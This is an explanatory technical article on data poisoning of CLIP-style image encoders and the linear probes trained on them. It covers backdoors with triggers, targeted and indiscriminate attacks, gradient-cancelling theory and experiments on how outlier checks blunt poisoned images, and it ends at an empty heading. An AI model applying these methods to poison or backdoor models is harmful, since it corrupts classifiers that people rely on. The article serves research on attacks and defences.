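# Data poisoning of CLIP-style image encoders and its effect on linear probes

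## CLIP, linear probing and the two places where poison can enter

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker wants. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method that OpenAI published in 2021 for learning about images from their captions. It produces an image encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Many users leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small linear classifier on the features, which is called linear probing. An attacker can poison either the captioned images used to train the encoder, which these users probably never saw, or the labelled images used to train their classifier.

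### How CLIP learns from captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from public internet sources. They first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly. An easier task, matching each image in a batch to its caption, worked better.

CLIP trains two networks together, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector. CLIP then maps both vectors linearly into a shared space and rescales them to length one, so the inner product of an image vector and a caption vector is their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. A batch of *N* image-caption pairs gives an *N* × *N* grid of similarities. Training raises the *N* similarities on the diagonal, which belong to the real pairs, and lowers the others.

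Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, write out the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. With *u* for image vectors and *v* for caption vectors, it is

$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_j, v_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j, v_k\rangle/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_k, v_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j, v_k\rangle/\tau)}
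$$

For each image, the first sum measures how much probability its own caption gets among all the captions in the batch. The second sum measures how much probability each caption's own image gets among all the images. CLIP also learns the temperature τ during training. The smaller τ is, the more a slight difference in similarity affects these probabilities.

This example uses a batch of three photographs, of a dog, a bus and a bowl of soup, each paired with its own caption. Partway through training, the encoders produce the following similarities (the numbers are invented), and τ is 0.1.

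| | Dog caption | Bus caption | Soup caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bus photo | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Soup photo | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Dividing the dog photo's row by 0.1 gives 3, 1 and 1, and exponentiating gives about 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7. The dog caption has 20.1 out of a total of 25.5, or 79%, and the negative logarithm of 0.79 is 0.24. For the bus photo, the right caption gets 74%, a term of 0.31. The soup photo is rather close to the dog caption, so its own caption gets only 51%, a term of 0.68. The second sum, taken down the columns, has terms of 0.31, 0.37 and 0.46. The loss is the average of the six terms, 0.39. Encoders that had learned nothing would give all nine cells the same value, and the loss would be log 3, about 1.10. The real task is much harder, since Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs.

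The formula doesn't check whether a caption is true, so pairing images with false captions is enough to poison captioned data. Swapping the dog and bus captions raises the dog photo's term from 0.24 to 2.24, because the caption now treated as correct has 11% of the row. The next training step will pull the dog photo and the bus caption together.

"CLIP-style" now covers many encoders besides the original. For example, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a multilingual family trained on captioning and other tasks as well as matching images with text. SigLIP 2 also replaces CLIP's batch-wide comparison with a loss that treats each image-text pair independently (*Person Re-ID in 2025*, 2026). Both kinds of training depend on captions that correctly match their images.

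### Two ways to classify with a trained encoder

The simplest use of a trained CLIP model is zero-shot classification, which needs no further training. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and passes it through the text encoder. A new image is assigned to the class whose description has features most similar to the image's. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. They also point out that this procedure is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder.

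A linear probe learns those weights from labelled images instead. The encoder *f* stays frozen, meaning that nothing in it changes any more, and the text encoder drops out altogether. On top of the features sits the linear classifier, or head, which has one weight vector *w* and one offset *b* for each of *K* classes. For an image *x*, the head computes the probability of class *c* as

$$
p(c \mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_c^{\top} f(x)+b_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(w_k^{\top} f(x)+b_k)}
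$$

Training fits the weights and offsets by ordinary logistic regression, minimising the average of −log *p*(correct class) over the labelled images, usually with a penalty on large weights. With 768 features and ten classes, there are only 7,690 parameters to fit, and because the loss is convex, training can't get stuck in a bad local minimum. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues raised accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% by fitting a linear head to CLIP's features.

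### Why people still use probes

Fitting a logistic regression as a linear probe is still useful in medicine, even though zero-shot models have improved a great deal since 2021 and large multimodal models can now answer questions about an image directly. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied MedGemma, a medical model from Google that answers questions about images, and MedSigLIP, the CLIP-style encoder inside it. On a set of skin-disease photographs called Fitzpatrick17k, the full model diagnosed 16.73% of cases correctly. MedSigLIP alone, used zero-shot, reached 28.37%, and a probe on the same encoder with eight labelled images per class reached 38.43%. The probe did worse than zero-shot classification, at 53.33% against 55.42%, on PAD-UFES-20, a set of skin lesions that was part of the encoder's own training data.

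Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) also reports mixed results, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe on MedSigLIP raised the AUC for grading diabetic eye disease from 0.759 to 0.857. Across eight tasks on tissue slides, the average hardly moved, from 0.870 to 0.878, and the AUC for cervical dysplasia fell from 0.889 to 0.864. Probes seem to help most where a short text description captures the classes badly, and trying one takes little compute.

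Researchers also use linear probes to measure the quality of an encoder's features. Radford and colleagues preferred them to fine-tuning, which retrains the encoder along with the head, because fine-tuning can hide faults in the features. Probes also have few settings to tune, which mattered because comparing 66 models on 27 datasets meant tuning 1,782 evaluations. Researchers still use probes to evaluate new training methods. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) reports probe accuracy on ImageNet and ten other datasets, and *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares training objectives with a single linear layer on frozen features. *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) uses a probe as one of two baselines for newer methods on satellite images. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) puts 17 probes at different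 depths of a frozen chest X-ray encoder to look for shortcuts in how it reaches a diagnosis.

So a poisoned probe can do harm either as a classifier that someone relies on or as the test that someone used to decide an encoder was good.

### Kinds of poisoning

Some poisoning attacks aim to degrade a whole model, while others aim to change its output on a small set of inputs. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, and Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) draw much the same one in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*.

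In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants one chosen image to receive a wrong label. For example, a seller of counterfeit handbags might want a marketplace's image classifier to label one product photo "umbrella". The classifier still labels every other handbag photo "handbag".

A backdoor works on any image that contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, used a small checkerboard patch. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), the attacker's label is "banana", so a successful backdoor makes the model label a picture of a dog, a church or a lorry "banana" whenever it contains the patch. In that study, 1,500 of the 500,000 image-caption training pairs were poisoned, or 0.3%.

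Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary images in general. For example, an attacker might add misleading leaf photographs to the training set of a plant-identification app to make it worse at identifying all kinds of plants. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning because it aims to make the model useless, and they trace it to early attacks on spam filters. In one attack, spam was filled with words typical of legitimate mail, and filters that learned from it began to throw out legitimate mail too.

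Unlearnable examples take the same aim to an extreme. Somebody slightly alters every item in a training set so that models learn little of use from it. The "attacker" may be the owner of the pictures, such as a photographer who adds faint noise to each picture in an online portfolio before a scraper arrives. In the version that Lu and colleagues study, an optimiser chooses the noise to make the training loss small. The model learns to predict the label from the noise, so it learns little that helps it classify ordinary photographs without the noise.

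In a clean-label attack, whatever its aim, the attacker can change the training images but has no control over their labels. This restriction is realistic when the victim, or someone the victim hires, does the labelling.

### Poison in the captioned images

The captioned data is the more exposed of the two sets because its builders gather it from the open web. An attacker posts images with misleading captions, and training a CLIP-style model on some of them changes the encoder. The victim may be someone else, who downloads the encoder, freezes it and trains a head on a few thousand carefully labeled images.

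The classifier can still go wrong even though every label in that last step is correct. The head assigns labels to regions of feature space, and it learns from real photographs of buses which region to label "bus". If the poison has moved the features of the attacker's dog photograph into that region, the head will label the dog a bus.

The attacker has little control over this outcome. Carlini and Terzis assume the attacker can insert a small number of pairs but has no access to the labelled data or the algorithm the victim later uses to train the head. They estimate that matching the poisoning rates of earlier attacks on supervised classifiers would mean altering a million images in CLIP's training set. They call this unrealistic, so they consider attackers who alter 100 to 10,000 times fewer. Yang and colleagues assume a more capable attacker, who knows the model's structure, training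 algorithm and settings, and can add up to 1% of the pre-training set, but cannot interfere with the training itself.

A false image-caption pair can also fail to affect a linear probe. Training lowers the loss on the pair by moving the embeddings of its image and caption together, which it can do by changing either encoder. If only the text encoder changes, a zero-shot classifier may go wrong but a probe will not, because it never uses the text encoder. Carlini and Terzis address this by pairing the same image with many different captions for the attacker's label, so that moving the features of one image is easier than moving those of every caption.

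### Poison in the labelled images

Lu and colleagues ask what happens if the encoder is sound and the poison enters afterwards, in the labelled images for the head. Write *D* for the clean labelled set, *P* for the attacker's additions and *h* for the head's weights and offsets. An indiscriminate attacker wants to solve

$$
\max_{P}\; \ell(\text{clean validation images};\, h^{*}) \quad \text{where} \quad h^{*} = \arg\min_{h}\; \ell(D \cup P;\, h)
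$$

Here ℓ is the head's loss on the frozen features. In the inner problem, the victim fits the best head to the poisoned training set. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the additions *P* so that this head does badly on clean images. The two problems are hard to solve together because each change to *P* changes the head the victim ends up with. The encoder *f* stays fixed, so the attacker can do damage only by moving the head's boundaries between classes.

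Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows far more, with access to the training data, the model including its pre-trained weights, and the training procedure, and who can also add examples. Knowing the weights is a modest assumption because so many encoders are free to download. Knowing the victim's own labelled images is a larger one, and results that depend on it are best read as showing what a well-informed attacker could do. The encoders in these experiments were trained on images without captions, but the set-up also applies to CLIP because a head receives only features, whatever encoder produced them.

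Lu and colleagues define the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned images added divided by the number of clean images, so adding 1,500 to 50,000 clean images counts as 3%, although the poisoned images make up 2.9% of the final set. The difference is trivial at low rates, but a rate of 100% on their scale means that half of the labelled training set is poison.

The two routes also differ in scale and in what the victim can do about them. Nobody can look through 400 million captioned images, but a probe's training set may be small enough for one person to check in an afternoon. However, with eight labelled images per class, a single bad one makes up an eighth of the head's training data for that class. Training a new head on clean labels completely removes poison in the labels, but poison in the encoder remains even if the new data is perfect, and everyone else who uses that encoder has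 the same problem.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a poisoned classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of targeted or triggered images that it gives the attacker's label. For a backdoor, the experimenter adds the trigger to many test images and counts how many get that label. For targeted poisoning, each poisoned model gives only one success or failure, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and reported the fraction in which the attack succeeded.

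The table below gives invented results for linear probes that sort images into ten classes, with 100 test images per class. The attacker's target label is "bus". Real buses do not count towards attack success, so the trigger is added only to the other 900 images.

| Classifier | Clean images labelled correctly | Clean accuracy | Triggered images labelled "bus" | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
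| No poison | 850 of 1,000 | 85.0% | 15 of 900 | 1.7% |
| Backdoor | 846 of 1,000 | 84.6% | 891 of 900 | 99.0% |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | 700 of 1,000 | 70.0% | no trigger | not applicable |

Anyone who looked only at clean accuracy would pass the backdoored classifier, because the difference is four images in a thousand, which a new random seed could produce. The ordinary test set contains no triggers, so accuracy on it doesn't measure how the classifier responds to them. The 1.7% in the top row comes from ordinary mistakes and is the baseline for the 99%.

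Poisoning can succeed with little change in clean accuracy. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports results for a model trained on Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million captioned web images. Clean accuracy was 33.43% without an attack and 32.23% after poisoning, while the attack success rate rose from zero to 95.83%. Indiscriminate poisoning, by contrast, aims to lower clean accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues note that routine performance monitoring usually reveals it. An owner will notice the drop if they have an unpoisoned test set and some idea of what accuracy to expect.

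## Theory: how far a few poisoned labels can move a linear head

In the nested problem above, an attacker who adds poisoned images *P* to a clean labelled set *D* has to plan around the victim's later training. A linear head is simple enough that researchers can sometimes calculate exactly how much poison a given amount of damage requires. Most of these results are for two classes.

### Why the nested problem is hard

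The obvious method is to start with some poisoned images and change them step by step in whatever direction raises the loss on clean images. Lu and colleagues point out that this gets nowhere. The clean loss depends on the poison only through the head, so as long as the head stays fixed, changing a poisoned image has no effect on the clean loss and the slope is exactly zero. The attacker has to work out how the retrained head would respond. Writing ℓ₁ for the loss on clean validation images and ℓ₂ for the victim's training loss, the slope is

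$$
\frac{d\ell_1}{dP} = -\,\nabla_{P}\nabla_{h}\,\ell_2\;\left(\nabla_{h}^{2}\,\ell_2\right)^{-1}\nabla_{h}\,\ell_1
$$

The middle factor is the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. For the head with 7,690 parameters, that matrix has 59 million entries, and it changes whenever the head's parameters change. Following the gradient may also lead only to a local maximum, missing better attacks.

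In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who can only flip labels in a two-class training set and wants the classifier to mislabel one chosen test point. They ask whether fewer than *k* flips would let some linear classifier fit all the altered labels and also give the test point the attacker's label. They prove this question is NP-complete, so no known method answers every case in a reasonable time as the dataset grows. The proof converts vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest nodes that touch every link in a network, into a poisoning problem.

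Worst-case hardness doesn't protect any particular dataset. Gupta and colleagues found that relabelling two training digits out of thousands was enough to allow a classifier that labels one handwritten 0 as a "4". Their definition only requires that such a classifier exists, though, and the victim's training might produce a different one that still labels the digit as 0.

### Gradient cancelling

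Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, avoid the nested problem by first choosing a bad head and then looking for poisoned data to add that would make training stop at that head. To get the bad head, they change the clean head's weights directly, without using any poison, in a direction that raises the loss, and they limit how far the weights may move.

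Call the target head *ĥ*, and write *z* for the features of an image and *y* for its label. The attacker then solves

$$
\min_{P}\;\frac{1}{2}\left\|\;\sum_{(z,y)\in D}\nabla_h \ell(z,y;\hat h)\;+\sum_{(z,y)\in P}\nabla_h \ell(z,y;\hat h)\;\right\|^2
$$

The first sum is the gradient from the clean data, which the attacker computes only once because *ĥ* is fixed. The second is the gradient from the poison. The attacker starts with copies of clean examples and shifts their features a little at a time until the two gradients cancel, and can leave their labels unchanged.

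Cancelling the gradient is enough because the loss of a linear head is convex. A convex function never falls below its tangents, and the tangent is flat where the gradient is zero, so no other head can have a lower loss. If the victim also penalises large weights, the attacker includes the penalty's gradient in the sum to be cancelled, and the minimum is then unique. A deep network trained end to end is less predictable than a linear probe, because a zero gradient there may mark a saddle point that training passes by.

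### An example with one weight

Suppose the encoder produces a single feature, which is +1 for 50 photographs of dogs and −1 for 50 photographs of buses. Dogs have the label +1 and buses −1. The signed feature is the feature times the label, so it is +1 for all 100 clean points. The head has one weight *w* and no offset, and it labels an image by the sign of *w* times the feature. It classifies every clean point correctly if *w* is positive and none if *w* is negative. The logistic loss on a point with signed feature *s* is log(1 + e^(−*ws*)).

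The attacker adds three points with signed feature −*r*. One of them might be an image labelled "dog" whose feature is −*r*, far out on the bus side. Training stops where the pull of the clean points equals the pull of the poison:

$$
\frac{100}{1+e^{w}} = \frac{3r}{1+e^{-rw}}
$$

Solving this for several values of *r* gives the following weights.

| Size of each poisoned feature, *r* | Weight after training | Clean accuracy |
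|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 100% |
| 42 | −0.01 | 0% |
| 77 | −0.017 | 0% |
| 1,000 | −0.004 | 0% |

The weight changes sign at *r* = 33.3. When the weight is zero, each point contributes a gradient half the size of its feature, so the three poisoned points outweigh the 100 clean ones once their features have a larger sum. If the victim discards every point whose feature is larger than the clean ones, *r* can't exceed 1 and the attacker needs more than 100 poisoned points to reverse the head.

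Suppose the attacker wants a weight of −1. At that weight, the clean points contribute a total gradient of magnitude 100/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73.1. A poisoned point contributes *r*/(1 + e^*r*) in the opposite direction, which peaks at 0.278 when *r* ≈ 1.28. Features larger than this contribute less because the head already fits the point's false label, and the logistic loss is nearly flat there. Dividing 73.1 by 0.278 shows that the attacker needs at least 263 poisoned points, whatever the size of their features.

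Heads with weights of −0.01 and −1 make the same mistakes. The head with weight −1 gives the wrong label a probability of 73%, compared with just over 50% for the other, but clean accuracy depends only on the predicted label. An attacker who just wants to lower clean accuracy can therefore use three poisoned points instead of 263, if the victim accepts features 42 times the normal size.

### Which heads an attacker can reach

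Lu, Kamath and Yu generalise the second calculation. They call a head reachable at a given poisoning rate if some set of additions makes the gradient vanish at that head. The rate ε is again the number of added points divided by the number of clean ones. For two classes and logistic loss, with no offset, a head *w* is out of reach whenever ε is below

$$
\tau(w) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\langle w,\, g_D(w)\rangle}{0.278}\right\}
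$$

Here *g_D*(*w*) is the average gradient over the clean points, and the denominator is the same peak as before. The formula comes from taking the inner product of the cancelling condition with *w*. Each poisoned point can then contribute at most 0.278 against the clean data, in any number of dimensions. For *w* = −1 in the example, the inner product is 0.731 and τ is 2.63, so the attack needs at least 2.63 poisoned points for every clean one.

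An attacker can reach a head with a negative inner product at any poisoning rate above zero. The weight of 3.5 in the table is an example. Training on the clean data alone would increase this weight further, so the attacker only has to prevent that increase.

The threshold depends on the loss. With squared error, a point's pull on the head grows without limit as its error grows, so an attacker can produce any head with an arbitrarily small amount of poison. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the result is weaker when there are more than two classes. For ten classes, the denominator rises to about 1.10, which lowers the threshold to a quarter of its two-class value, and crossing it no longer guarantees that the attack succeeds.

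These results assume that the attacker knows the clean data and the loss and can put poisoned points anywhere. If the victim restricts where points may lie, the heads ruled out by the threshold remain unreachable, and some of the others may become unreachable too. The theory also applies to a linear head on a frozen encoder, with the encoder's features as the inputs.

In a test on a toy dataset with two features, Lu, Kamath and Yu cut accuracy from 100% to zero when the rate reached τ and failed to do so below it. They also attacked a logistic regression on the raw pixels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Clean accuracy was 92.35%, and the target head scored 21.48% and had a τ of 115%. Poisoning at a rate of 10% lowered accuracy by 63.83 percentage points, close to the 70.87-point drop that reaching the target would have caused. As in the one-weight example, the damage can be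 severe even if training never reaches the target, so τ is a poor guide to how much accuracy the model will keep. The size of the poisoned values mattered more in this test. When they clipped the poisoned data to the range of the clean data, the same 10% lowered accuracy by 26.77 points.

### When the clean data resist

A poisoning attack that severely harms a linear classifier on one dataset can have almost no effect on another. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute the difference to how far apart the classes are, how widely each class spreads, and how large a region the poisoned points may occupy.

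They solve one case exactly. Two equally common classes follow bell curves along a single feature, with the same standard deviation σ and with centres that lie 2*a* apart. The poison must lie between −*u* and *u*, a range wide enough to meet some mild conditions. The victim uses the hinge loss, which is zero for points that are correct by a sufficient margin and rises in a straight line for the rest. The weight can only be +1 or −1, though the offset is free. The best possible attack then puts all its points at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. If the range and the poisoning rate are large enough, the weight flips and the head gets nearly everything wrong. Otherwise the attack slides the boundary by some distance *s*, and the error becomes

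$$
\frac{1}{2}\left[\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{a-s}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{a+s}{\sigma}\right)\right]
$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the centres four standard deviations apart, the clean error is 2.3%, and sliding the boundary by one standard deviation raises it to 8.0%. With the centres six apart, the same slide raises the error from 0.1% to 1.1%. Wide separation also makes a flip harder, because a flipped head would have a very high loss on the clean data.

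For data of any shape, Suya and colleagues prove only an upper bound. Let *w* be the weights of the clean head, and let Size be the difference between the largest and smallest values of *w*·*z* that the victim permits. With the hinge loss, the error after the best attack is at most

$$
\text{clean loss} + \varepsilon\,(1+\text{Size})
$$

At a poisoning rate of 3%, the poison adds at most 0.09 to the bound if Size is 2. If Size is 40, the bound is above 1 and gives no information.

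To compare real datasets, they measured the distance between the class averages along *w*, then divided it once by the spread within the classes and once by Size. Higher ratios should mean more resistance to poisoning. They then ran the strongest known attacks on linear support vector machines, which use the hinge loss, adding 3% poison.

| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ Size |
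|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (dogs or fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam or not) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

High clean accuracy did not reliably indicate resistance to poisoning. The filtered Enron set had the lowest clean error in the table but the largest rise in error, while Adult had a high clean error that rose only slightly. The ratios are much better than clean accuracy at sorting the datasets by resistance, but they can't predict the size of the rise, and seven datasets are too few to establish that separation causes the resistance. For Adult, the ratios fit the rise only when computed on the test points that the clean model classified correctly.

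The most relevant test for linear probes comes from Suya and colleagues, who trained image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and saved one network at several stages of training. They then fitted a linear model to the frozen features from each stage to tell trucks from ships, keeping each poisoned feature within the range found in clean images. Better-trained networks separated the two classes more widely, and poisoning then raised the error less. The rise in error had a correlation of −0.98 with each ratio used to measure separation. The results were similar when the networks had been trained without images of trucks or ships. This suggests that a strong encoder gives its users some protection against poisoned labels, as long as the encoder itself is clean.

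### Backdoors in a linear head

The limits discussed so far apply to accuracy on ordinary images. A backdoor can need less poisoned data because it doesn't have to counteract the clean data.

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, calculate how the success of a backdoor grows with the amount of poison. Their inputs are random Gaussian vectors, half labelled +1 and half −1 without regard to their content. The attacker takes a share θ of the whole training set, all of it labelled −1, adds a fixed trigger of length α to each of these inputs and changes their labels to +1. The victim fits a least-squares regression with a penalty on large weights and labels new inputs by the sign of the output. When the dataset is large and the penalty tiny, the average output on a triggered input works out as

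$$
\mu = \frac{\alpha^2\theta}{1+\alpha^2\theta}
$$

The published formula is twice this. The extra factor of two looks like a mistake, because a very strong trigger would then push the output towards 2 even though every poisoned example has the label 1. It doesn't affect the main finding that success grows in proportion to θ while θ is small and then levels off.

For 50,000 training images with 768 features each and a trigger three times as long as the standard deviation of one feature, the corrected average and the published variance give an attack success rate of 53% with 50 poisoned images, 56% with 100, 74% with 500 and 93% with 1,500. The rate starts at 50% because a classifier with nothing to learn labels half of all inputs +1 by chance. For the same reason, clean accuracy is 50% whatever the attacker does, so this calculation can't show how poisoning affects it. A real probe has true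 class differences that compete with the trigger, so these percentages don't predict how often an attack on one would succeed.

One poisoned point can be enough if it is large. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove this for a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights. Their attacker doesn't see the clean data, but knows the number of clean points *n*, a limit *R* on their length, the training settings and the range of the classifier's outputs. The attacker picks a random direction, which in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to every clean point. If no clean point has a cosine above τ′ with that direction, the backdoor works on every clean input as long as the poisoned point has a length *r* of more than

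$$
\frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau' R+\sqrt{n^2\tau'^2R^2+\frac{4}{C}}\right)
$$

where *C* is the weight that the victim gives to errors relative to the penalty. With 50,000 clean feature vectors of length one in 768 dimensions, τ′ has to be about 0.19 for a 99% guarantee, so the poisoned vector must be over 9,000 times as long as a clean one. This is a worst-case figure, and Peinemann and colleagues found that much shorter points succeeded on real datasets. A victim who rescales every feature vector to length one, as CLIP does in its shared space, would still rule out anything longer than the clean data.

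The requirement is far lower if there is a direction in which the clean data have no component. A poisoned point in that direction only needs a length above 1/√*C*, however many clean points there are. Training fits one part of the head to the clean data and a separate part to the poison. The second part doesn't affect clean inputs, so the head labels them exactly as it would have without the poison. Peinemann and colleagues didn't study whether a filter would detect the poisoned point.

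They also say an earlier result by Hoang shows that one well-chosen point can make any head optimal, in both linear and logistic regression. This agrees with the reachability theory for squared error. But it can't hold for every head in logistic regression with two ordinary labels, because in the one-weight example a single point contributes at most 0.278 of the 73.1 needed.

### From features back to images

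In all of these calculations, the attacker chooses features directly. A real attacker can only supply images, and there may be no natural-looking photograph with the features the attacker wants. For example, if the encoder never produces features with a component in the unused direction, neither a poisoned image nor a triggered one can make use of that direction.

Restricting the attacker to features that real images can produce can't make an attack easier, so any head the attacker couldn't produce without the restriction remains impossible to produce. The upper bound of Suya and colleagues also remains valid if the permitted region includes more than real images can produce. Findings that a small amount of poison is enough don't automatically carry over. For example, the three points in the one-weight example reverse the head only if some images have features 42 times the normal size.

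Lu and colleagues tried to make poisoned images in three stages. They chose a bad head as the target, used gradient cancelling to find poisoned features, and then looked for images with those features. Training on the poisoned features brought the head almost exactly to the target. To get the images, they trained a decoder to turn features back into pictures. Working from the frozen features alone, it couldn't recover the details and produced blurred images. Giving it access to the encoder's intermediate layers made the images sharp, but they mostly reproduced the original photographs and lost much of the poison.

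Their other method adjusts an ordinary photograph *x*₀ directly. For a wanted feature vector *z*, it looks for the image *x* that minimises

$$
\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|f(x)-z\|^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|x-x_0\|^2
$$

The first term brings the image's features close to the target features, and the second keeps the image close to the photograph. Lowering β made the attack stronger but added easily visible noise. Neither method reproduced the target head exactly with a limited number of normal-looking images, and accuracy fell much less than it had with the poisoned features alone.

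Suitable images may still exist, and a better search might find them. The difficulty surprised Lu and colleagues, because tiny changes to an image's pixels can move its features a long way.

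## Experiments that poison the labelled images used to train the head

Poisoned features are hard to turn into normal-looking images, which gives a linear head a good deal of protection in practice. Lu and colleagues added 1,500 poisoned images to a training set of 50,000 and trained a head on a frozen CLIP encoder. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 41 percentage points when the poisoned images could look like anything, and by 4 to 7 points when they had to resemble photographs.

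Few later studies poison a linear head on a CLIP-style encoder. The closest study of targeted poisoning uses another kind of encoder, and recent backdoor studies on frozen CLIP models mostly attack learned text prompts. Linear heads on pre-trained image encoders are common, however. Suya and colleagues point out that Amazon's SageMaker service trains them.

### The test on a CLIP encoder

Lu and colleagues tested poisoning on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The encoder was CLIP's ResNet-50, a convolutional network whose weights OpenAI released. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the data, the encoder and the training. They made each poisoned image by changing the pixels of a clean training image and keeping its label. They then trained a new head on the clean and poisoned images together, for 100 passes through the data, and measured its accuracy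 on the unaltered test images.

They first applied gradient cancelling directly to the pixels of the 1,500 images. In one version, the pixels could take any value. In the other, they clipped the values to the range of clean images and penalised any change from the original photograph.

They also used their three-stage method, which starts with a bad head, calculates poisoned features from it, and then produces the images. The last stage was feature matching, which directly adjusts photographs to bring their features closer to the poisoned ones. Each search starts from the training image whose features are already closest to the poisoned features. The poisoned image keeps that image's label, which may differ from the label the attacker assumed when calculating the features, so this step may weaken the attack somewhat.

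| What the attacker adds | Clean accuracy | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.30% | – |
| Images with any pixel values | 51.10% | 41.20 |
| Images kept close to real photographs | 87.91% | 4.39 |
| Images from feature matching, without outliers | 85.25% | 7.05 |
| Features, with no images | 49.31% | 42.99 |

The 7.05-point fall in accuracy nearly doubles the number of mistakes the head makes on the 10,000 test images, from 770 to 1,475.

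No real attacker could add features directly, as in the last row, but the result helps to show where the three-stage method loses strength. The bad head scored 44.51 points below the clean one, and the poisoned features lowered the score by 42.99 points, so the first two stages worked almost perfectly. The poisoned images lowered it by only 7.05 points. Poisoned features can easily damage the head, and most of its protection comes from the difficulty of finding normal-looking images with those features.

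Outlier removal also accounts for part of that difference, but Lu and colleagues don't report a CLIP result without it. They do for an encoder trained with MoCo v3, a method that learns from images without captions. Poisoned features lowered that head's accuracy by 43.02 points. Feature matching lowered it by 21.53 points, or by 7.21 once outliers were removed. Turning features into images therefore accounts for about 60% of the attack's lost strength, and outlier removal for the other 40%. The split may be similar for CLIP, since the two encoders gave similar results in the tests they shared.

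### Oversized pixel values and outlier removal

The 41-point fall probably depends on pixel values too large for an ordinary image file to store. A standard JPEG gives each colour a value from 0 to 255, and clean photographs already use most of that range. On the MoCo encoder, the unrestricted attack produced values about 290 times the size of clean ones at a poisoning rate of 3%, and still 14 times the size at a rate of 100%, where the poisoning was spread over many more images. The pictures also look like noise, so anyone who opened one would see that its label made no sense. This attack mainly threatens a victim who accepts raw arrays of numbers without checking their range.

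Lu and colleagues imposed the limit on pixel values together with the penalty for moving away from the photograph, so their results don't show how much damage an attacker could do with images that look like noise but are still valid files.

Feature matching also produced oversized values, but in fewer images. On the MoCo encoder, most of the poisoned images stayed within the normal range, but some fell far outside it. Lu and colleagues removed those outliers and retrained the head at two values of β, the weight given to keeping each poisoned image close to its original photograph.

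| β | Outliers among 1,500 images | Fall before removal | Fall after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 181 | 21.53 | 7.21 |
| 0.1 | 274 | 33.45 | 6.65 |

At the stricter setting, removing 12% of the poisoned images undid two-thirds of the damage. At the looser setting, the attack did much more damage before removal but slightly less after it, because more of the damage came from images that a simple range check would catch.

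This check requires no knowledge of the attack and should remove few clean images, which lie within the normal range by definition. But it doesn't stop the attack entirely. The 1,319 images left at the stricter setting lowered accuracy by more than the 4.40 points lost to the 1,500 images from gradient cancelling with restricted pixels. The attacker in this test also did not plan for the check, so the results may overstate how well it works.

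### Other encoders and higher poisoning rates

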